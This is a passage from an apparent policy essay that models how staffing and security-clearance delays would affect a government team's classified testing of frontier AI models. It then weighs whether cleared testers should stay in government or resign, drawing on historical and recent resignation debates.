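| Three retained, both faster | Day 210, early August 2027 | Day 256, mid-September 2027 |
| None retained | Day 436, mid-March 2028 | Day 406, mid-February 2028 |
| None retained, faster vetting | Day 336, early December 2027 | Day 306, early November 2027 |
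| None retained, hiring twice as fast | Day 386, late January 2028 | Day 356, late December 2027 |

If three people are retained, faster vetting brings the first test forward by only 15 days, while faster hiring brings it forward by 50. Doing both gains six days more than faster hiring alone, because the team is then waiting for the model to be available on the classified network. Vetting has a much larger effect on when the team reaches full strength, which happens 100 days sooner if clearances take half as long.

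Clearances do set the pace if nobody stays on the team. The new team lead then needs a first clearance, and the first test can't go ahead without a lead, so it finishes 170 days later than it otherwise would. The team is fully staffed a month before it finishes that test. In this case, faster vetting saves 100 days and faster hiring saves 50.

The lead alone accounts for that 170-day difference. The elicitation engineer and the statistician don't need clearances, so CAISSI could replace them long before the test begins. If CAISSI found a cleared lead at another agency, that person could be ready on day 167, and the test would again finish on day 266. Recruiting someone who already has a clearance would therefore help more than clearing a newcomer twice as fast.

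The result also depends on Becker's skills. If he couldn't write the questions and the test had to wait for Ruiz, it would finish on day 436, even if the team kept all three of the others. Before considering average clearance times, a manager planning a rebuild should look for posts where only an uncleared newcomer can do the work.

Different assumptions could easily change the answer. If a polygraph backlog stretched the wait for access to compartments from 45 days to 120, the first test would finish 75 days later, which is five times the delay that faster vetting would save. If the team had to wait a year for a secure room before it could write or run the test, it would finish on day 455, in early April 2028, and neither faster hiring nor faster vetting would make that date earlier. If CAISSI spent nine months waiting for permission to hire, as CISA may have done, every date would be nine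 months later.

### How many models the team would miss

The NSA already had Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic then released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 by September, and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about one new version every ten weeks. OpenAI released its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, also in November.

At that rate, Anthropic alone would release three or four new versions in the 266 days before CAISI finished its first classified test. Losing the three remaining staff would delay the test long enough for about two more. Faster vetting would save only 15 days, about a fifth of the gap between releases.

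The gap may grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

If CAISSI's classified team misses a release, the NSA may still test it, and CAISSI's uncleared staff can run open tests from the first day. Later classified tests should be quicker than the first because the team can reuse its questions and its network. The team could realistically review a model within the 30 days that the June order allows only once it has both.

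## Whether keeping a clearance is a reason to stay in government

In the sample timeline, replacing the cleared team lead with an uncleared newcomer delayed the first classified test by 170 days. A delay that long supports an argument that cleared testers should stay in government even if they have come to dislike the job. The argument has four premises:

1. Few people can test AI models and also hold the clearance the work requires.
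2. Replacing one of them takes a long time.
3. A later government will rebuild classified testing and want these people back.
4. Anyone who leaves forfeits the clearance.

The premises about scarcity and delay hold for some jobs. The other two are shakier.

### Scarcity and delay

Millions of people are eligible for classified information, and LawAI reports that frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. The number of people who belong to both groups is unknown but probably small, since LawAI describes the government's AI teams as small and overextended.

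A tester can keep a clearance and still lose the skill that made it useful. Knowledge of AI goes out of date much faster than a weapons scientist's knowledge does. LawAI points out that AI changes so fast that the most current experts usually work at the frontier, mostly outside government. At its recent pace, Anthropic alone would release about eleven more versions of its top model between December 2026 and January 2029. An engineer who tests those versions early would stay current, but one whose manager assigns them paperwork instead would fall behind.

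Replacing staff is slow mainly when an agency has to clear a newcomer, because hiring someone who already has a clearance avoids most of the delay. Vetting may also be faster by 2029 if AI shortens background checks as much as the official quoted by DiMolfetta hopes.

A clearance holder should therefore be compared with a capable person who could get a clearance, not with someone who never could. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar comparison in a quiz for people thinking of working in a Republican administration. Holding a clearance earns four points and expecting to be able to get one earns two, toward the 11 that mark a strong candidate. The scores are only a rule of thumb, but under them half of a holder's four points come from already having the clearance.

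### Whether a later government would want them back

In one discouraging precedent, the State Department lost its best China specialists in the 1950s to the anti-communist purges associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House in the years after John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he recalled that the new administration overhauled the department's Far East bureau last. Significant staff changes there began only in December, and even then there was "virtually no effort to bring back" the experts. He thought a narrow election victory and memories of McCarthy had made Kennedy's team cautious about Asia.

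Rehiring a little-known AI tester would be far less controversial, and so less risky for a new president, than rehiring a diplomat whom senators had publicly attacked. But the diplomat's case shows that a new administration doesn't automatically bring people back, even when it needs what they know.

Rebuilding might also begin before there is a new president. CISA is already hiring again under the administration that cut its staff. Alternatively, a future president of either party might leave the classified tests with the NSA and never rebuild CAISI's team. Some rebuilding seems likely because CAISI has supporters in both parties, but it is much less likely to need any particular person.

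### The election calendar

If a tester left on December 6, 2026, the 24 months in which eligibility generally stays usable would end on December 6, 2028, 45 days before the inauguration on January 20, 2029. Under established practice, the tester would need a new full investigation to return on the new president's first day.

Staying until just after January 20, 2027 probably wouldn't solve the problem. The later a tester returns to cleared work, the later they would have to leave government, and hardly anyone would return on inauguration day. If CAISSI began recruiting that day and took the average 101 days to make an offer, the tester would return on May 1, 2029. If the new government first spent nine months deciding to rebuild, the tester would return on January 29, 2030.

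| Case | Return to cleared work | Must have left after (24-month limit) | Must have left after (36-month limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on inauguration day | January 20, 2029 | January 20, 2027 | January 20, 2026 |
| Recruiting starts on inauguration day | May 1, 2029 | May 1, 2027 | May 1, 2026 |
| Recruiting starts nine months later | January 29, 2030 | January 29, 2028 | January 29, 2027 |

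The last column uses the government's newer three-year period, which should be in general use by 2029. Under that rule, the tester who left on December 6, 2026 could return without a full investigation in the first two cases but would be 54 days too late in the third.

The fourth premise is wrong about short absences but roughly right about long ones. It may be most accurate for Q clearances, which can be harder to restore, so a weapons scientist should ask the Energy Department about its rules before resigning.

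### What the clearance is worth

A simple estimate shows how much these doubts matter. The value of keeping a clearance is the product of four numbers: the chance that the government rebuilds classified testing and uses this person in the work, the months of delay avoided, the value of a month's work, and the share of that work nobody else could supply. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Nuclear specialist with a Q | Machine-learning engineer with Top Secret/SCI |
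|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rebuilding happens and uses this person | 30% | 40% |
| Months of delay avoided | 5 | 5 |
| Value lost in each month of delay (1 = a full month of the person's normal work) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share nobody else could supply | 60% | 20% |
| Value of keeping the clearance | 0.9 months of work | 0.2 months of work |

The five months are the difference between about six months for a first clearance and one month for restoring an old one. The specialist can do almost none of the job without a Q clearance. The engineer could spend the wait building tools and practicing on unclassified problems, so each month of delay wastes only half a month's work. Other engineers could do most of this engineer's work, while few weapons scientists understand AI models.

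On these numbers, keeping the clearance saves about 27 days of the specialist's work and six days of the engineer's. These results depend heavily on the guesses. The specialist's saving rises to about five months with an 80 percent chance, seven months and a 90 percent share, and falls to about two days with a 10 percent chance, two months and a 30 percent share.

Those gains can justify putting off a departure for a few months, but rarely for two years. The inauguration is about 25 and a half months after December 6, 2026. If the specialist's work elsewhere would be just 4 percent more valuable over that time, leaving would gain more than the clearance is worth. For the engineer, the break-even point is below 1 percent. If the specialist stayed only until May 2027, the outside work would have to be almost a fifth more valuable to outweigh the clearance.

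The estimate leaves out what the person achieves while staying, which usually matters more. A tester who is finding dangerous flaws in new models has a good reason to stay even if the clearance has no future value.

### The case for staying

After the 2016 election, many lawyers and former officials published advice for people who feared what the new administration might ask of them. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) collects this advice. Several writers argued that whoever replaced conscientious officials would be less experienced and less principled. Susan Hennessey, a national security lawyer, thought it would be a mistake to "stay home to satisfy ideals of personal integrity", because that would make nobody safer. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare, saw no moral problem in civil service jobs unconnected to abuses. He added that resigning over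 a specific illegal order is more powerful than resigning in advance.

The case for staying is stronger in classified work. Rudesill argues in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics* (2025) that professional ethics matter most in classified settings, where Congress, the courts and the public have little chance to correct mistakes. If a political appointee wanted to bury a finding that a new model could help attackers, a cleared tester might be the only person able to object, because outside critics wouldn't know the finding existed.

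The complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment shows what someone can do from inside the government. An intelligence official learned that Trump had made what the official considered a corrupt phone call to a foreign leader, and reported it to a CIA lawyer. When the official found out that someone involved in the alleged wrongdoing was also investigating it, he contacted a congressional staff member and filed a formal complaint. Someone who had resigned in 2017 would probably never have heard about the call.

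In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, the philosopher David Luban describes a far more extreme example, Helmuth James von Moltke, a lawyer who opposed the Nazis but advised the German military's intelligence service. Moltke was often alone in objecting to war crimes, yet Clark says he repeatedly persuaded his superiors to respect international law. Luban calls officials like him, who use their posts to soften terrible policies, "desk mitigators".

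Persuasion's *Don't Quit, You Wavering Bureaucrat* also argues for staying to protect the institution, warning that an independent civil service, once lost, "may take generations to restore". In early 2025, *Ask a career advisor*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told an official with four years in AI policy that staying "could make sense" for someone who wanted to have an impact, partly because a shortage of such people might get worse.

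Nearly all of these arguments concern what a person can do now. They support a tester who uses a clearance to do honest work or challenge dishonest work, but give little support to someone who has no influence and is only keeping the clearance current.

### The case for resigning

Luban took a harder line in 2016. In Just Security's *The Case Against Serving*, he drew on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that officials who stay under an authoritarian government support the regime, whatever they privately think. Most staff play no direct part in wrongdoing, so they can't reduce it, and their presence makes it look normal. Luban thought they should leave if they had a "realistic, non-ruinous exit option". He also wrote that the case for serving becomes "compelling" if the worst fears prove false, so his argument depends on how bad the government is.

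In *Response*, Newland (2021) makes the most persuasive case against staying, drawing on her two years in the Justice Department office that reviews draft presidential orders. She took on troubling assignments to make the orders less cruel and more lawful, and sometimes yelled at her bosses. After the 2020 election, when Trump's campaign lacked similarly skilled lawyers and lost in court, she concluded that her skill had made the orders easier to defend in court and given the administration a "mirage of stability and respectability". She now thinks she and her colleagues should have resigned early.

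A good tester could have the same effect. If officials told the public that secret tests had shown a model to be safe, while ignoring results that suggested it wasn't, the tester's competence would make the claim more credible even though no outsider could check it. But Newland doesn't think the government lawyers who were investigating the administration or prosecuting ordinary Medicare fraud should have left. A scientist who checks whether models give correct advice about nuclear weapons looks more like the fraud prosecutors, provided the results reach people who use them honestly.

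Other writers reject the calculation. In February 2025, seven Justice Department lawyers resigned over an order to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. *Can Ethical People Work in the Trump Administration?* (2025) quotes one of them, Hagan Scotten, on the tradition of resigning "in a last-ditch effort to head off a serious mistake". *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) argues that refusing to take part in a corrupt act would have made sense even if obeying had let the lawyers soften other harms. On that view, the time saved on a clearance, however long, could not justify falsifying a test.

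Most disagreements at work are less serious than that. Jill Habig, the founder of the Public Rights Project, told The Washington Times (2024) that federal employees should set aside their political and policy views but not their legal and ethical obligations. A tester who would have chosen a different threshold for dangerous models has a much weaker moral reason to quit than one whose manager wants a false result.

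In his account of Vietnam, Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet about one bad decision to preserve their influence over the next. Those who did object often had little effect. George Ball, a senior diplomat, served as the official devil's advocate on Vietnam, and his colleagues listened politely but still escalated the war. A tester who stays mainly to keep a clearance has a strong reason not to object, because objecting could lead to losing it. This can discourage the honesty that would make staying worthwhile. Newland noted that it is much easier to make life difficult for an employee with a clearance than to fire one.

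### Speech, influence and removal

Testers who leave can criticize the government more freely, but they gain less freedom than most officials do, because the secrecy agreement and the review of writing related to SCI still apply. An engineer who worked mostly on open methods could say a great deal about how the government tests models, while a weapons scientist could say very little about the most important results. Speaking out can also affect colleagues. The former officials in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

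Wittes suggested that those who stay record their objections "in the least classified format available", which lets more investigators and members of Congress read them later. Staff can also report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

Staying also means giving up work elsewhere, such as testing models at an AI company or advising Congress. After two years, Newland came to think she could do more good from outside, and she worried that cynicism was damaging her judgment. A former Foreign Service officer argued similarly in Princeton Alumni Weekly that leaving may be the better way to serve once policymakers stop listening to experts. LawAI warns, though, that ethics rules can restrict the later work of people who leave.

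A resignation by itself rarely stops a policy. More than 20 technology staff quit Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency in February 2025 rather than help "dismantle critical public services", but WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE* (2025) called the resignations only a temporary setback for Musk. Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* reports that 154,000 federal workers took buyouts, so one quiet departure would attract little attention.

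Clark found that resignation is most powerful as a threat, when several important officials make it together. If cleared testers are scarce, seven of them threatening to leave could have more influence than one who stays silently for two years. Scarcity, the reason for staying, would therefore also give testers some power to demand honest conditions. That power has limits. Rudesill argues that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the traditional threat of resignation pointless in the military by firing 17 generals and admirals.

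People who choose to stay in government may still lose their jobs. In June 2026 the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff within days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). Rudesill lists officers who lost their posts in 2025, including the head of the NSA after an accusation of disloyalty and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after a draft report on airstrikes in Iran contradicted the president.

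A job can also change while someone holds it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to move to the White House and report to two of the president's advisers. An official who had stayed because the center was independent might find that it no longer had much independence.

If a tester faced a 20 percent chance of removal each year, they would have about a 62 percent chance of still being in the job at the inauguration. But removal alone wouldn't waste the time spent staying, because the 24 months would start on the day of dismissal. Someone who lost the job in mid-2028 could still return quickly in 2029. Revoking the clearance for political reasons would be much worse, because the person would lose the benefit they had stayed to protect.

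### Other ways to keep a clearance

Staying and quitting aren't the only choices.

| Choice | Effect on the clearance | Influence over testing | Freedom to speak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stays current | Whatever the post allows now | Narrow | The person may have to support work they oppose |
| Move to another agency | Eligibility stays current if the new job needs the same level, but the person needs new access to compartments | Depends on the new job | Narrow | The person still works for the same administration |
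| Move to a cleared contractor or FFRDC | Eligibility stays current while the job requires it | Can run tests and advise, but officials decide | Limited by the employer and the contract | The customer may be the agency the person left |
| Leave cleared work | Access ends, and eligibility usually stays usable for 24 months | None inside government, perhaps more outside | Widest, except for secrets | A long absence requires a new investigation |

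The best choice depends on what the person objects to. Someone with a bad manager or a job with little meaningful work can solve the problem by moving to another agency. Someone who objects to how the NSA uses test results would gain little by joining a contractor that runs the same tests for the NSA. For someone who objects to the whole administration, only the last choice may help.

Someone who only wants to keep a clearance is usually better off working for a contractor or FFRDC than staying in a government job with little real work. The new job keeps the 24-month reinstatement window from running out and lets them practice their skills, but it is hard to find one that requires both the right clearance and AI testing.

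Money also affects the decision. One official who wrote to Lawfare in 2016 couldn't resign "without a lot of financial planning" and asked how to serve well instead. Someone in that position could use the months before a planned departure to save and look for another cleared job.

### Questions for an official to answer

- What has your work changed in the past six months?
- If you left tomorrow, who could do your job, and how soon?
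- How much of the job could you do without a clearance while waiting for a new one?
- On what date could you realistically return to cleared work, and what is the date 24 months earlier?
- Will the office that might rehire you confirm in writing which time limit it applies?
- Do officials use your work to support claims you believe are false?
- What would you refuse to do, and have you written it down?
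- When did you last keep quiet to protect your position, and what did you gain?
- Could a contractor or another agency use your clearance for work you support?
- What could you do or say outside government without breaking your secrecy agreements?
- Would you stay in this job if your clearance could never expire?
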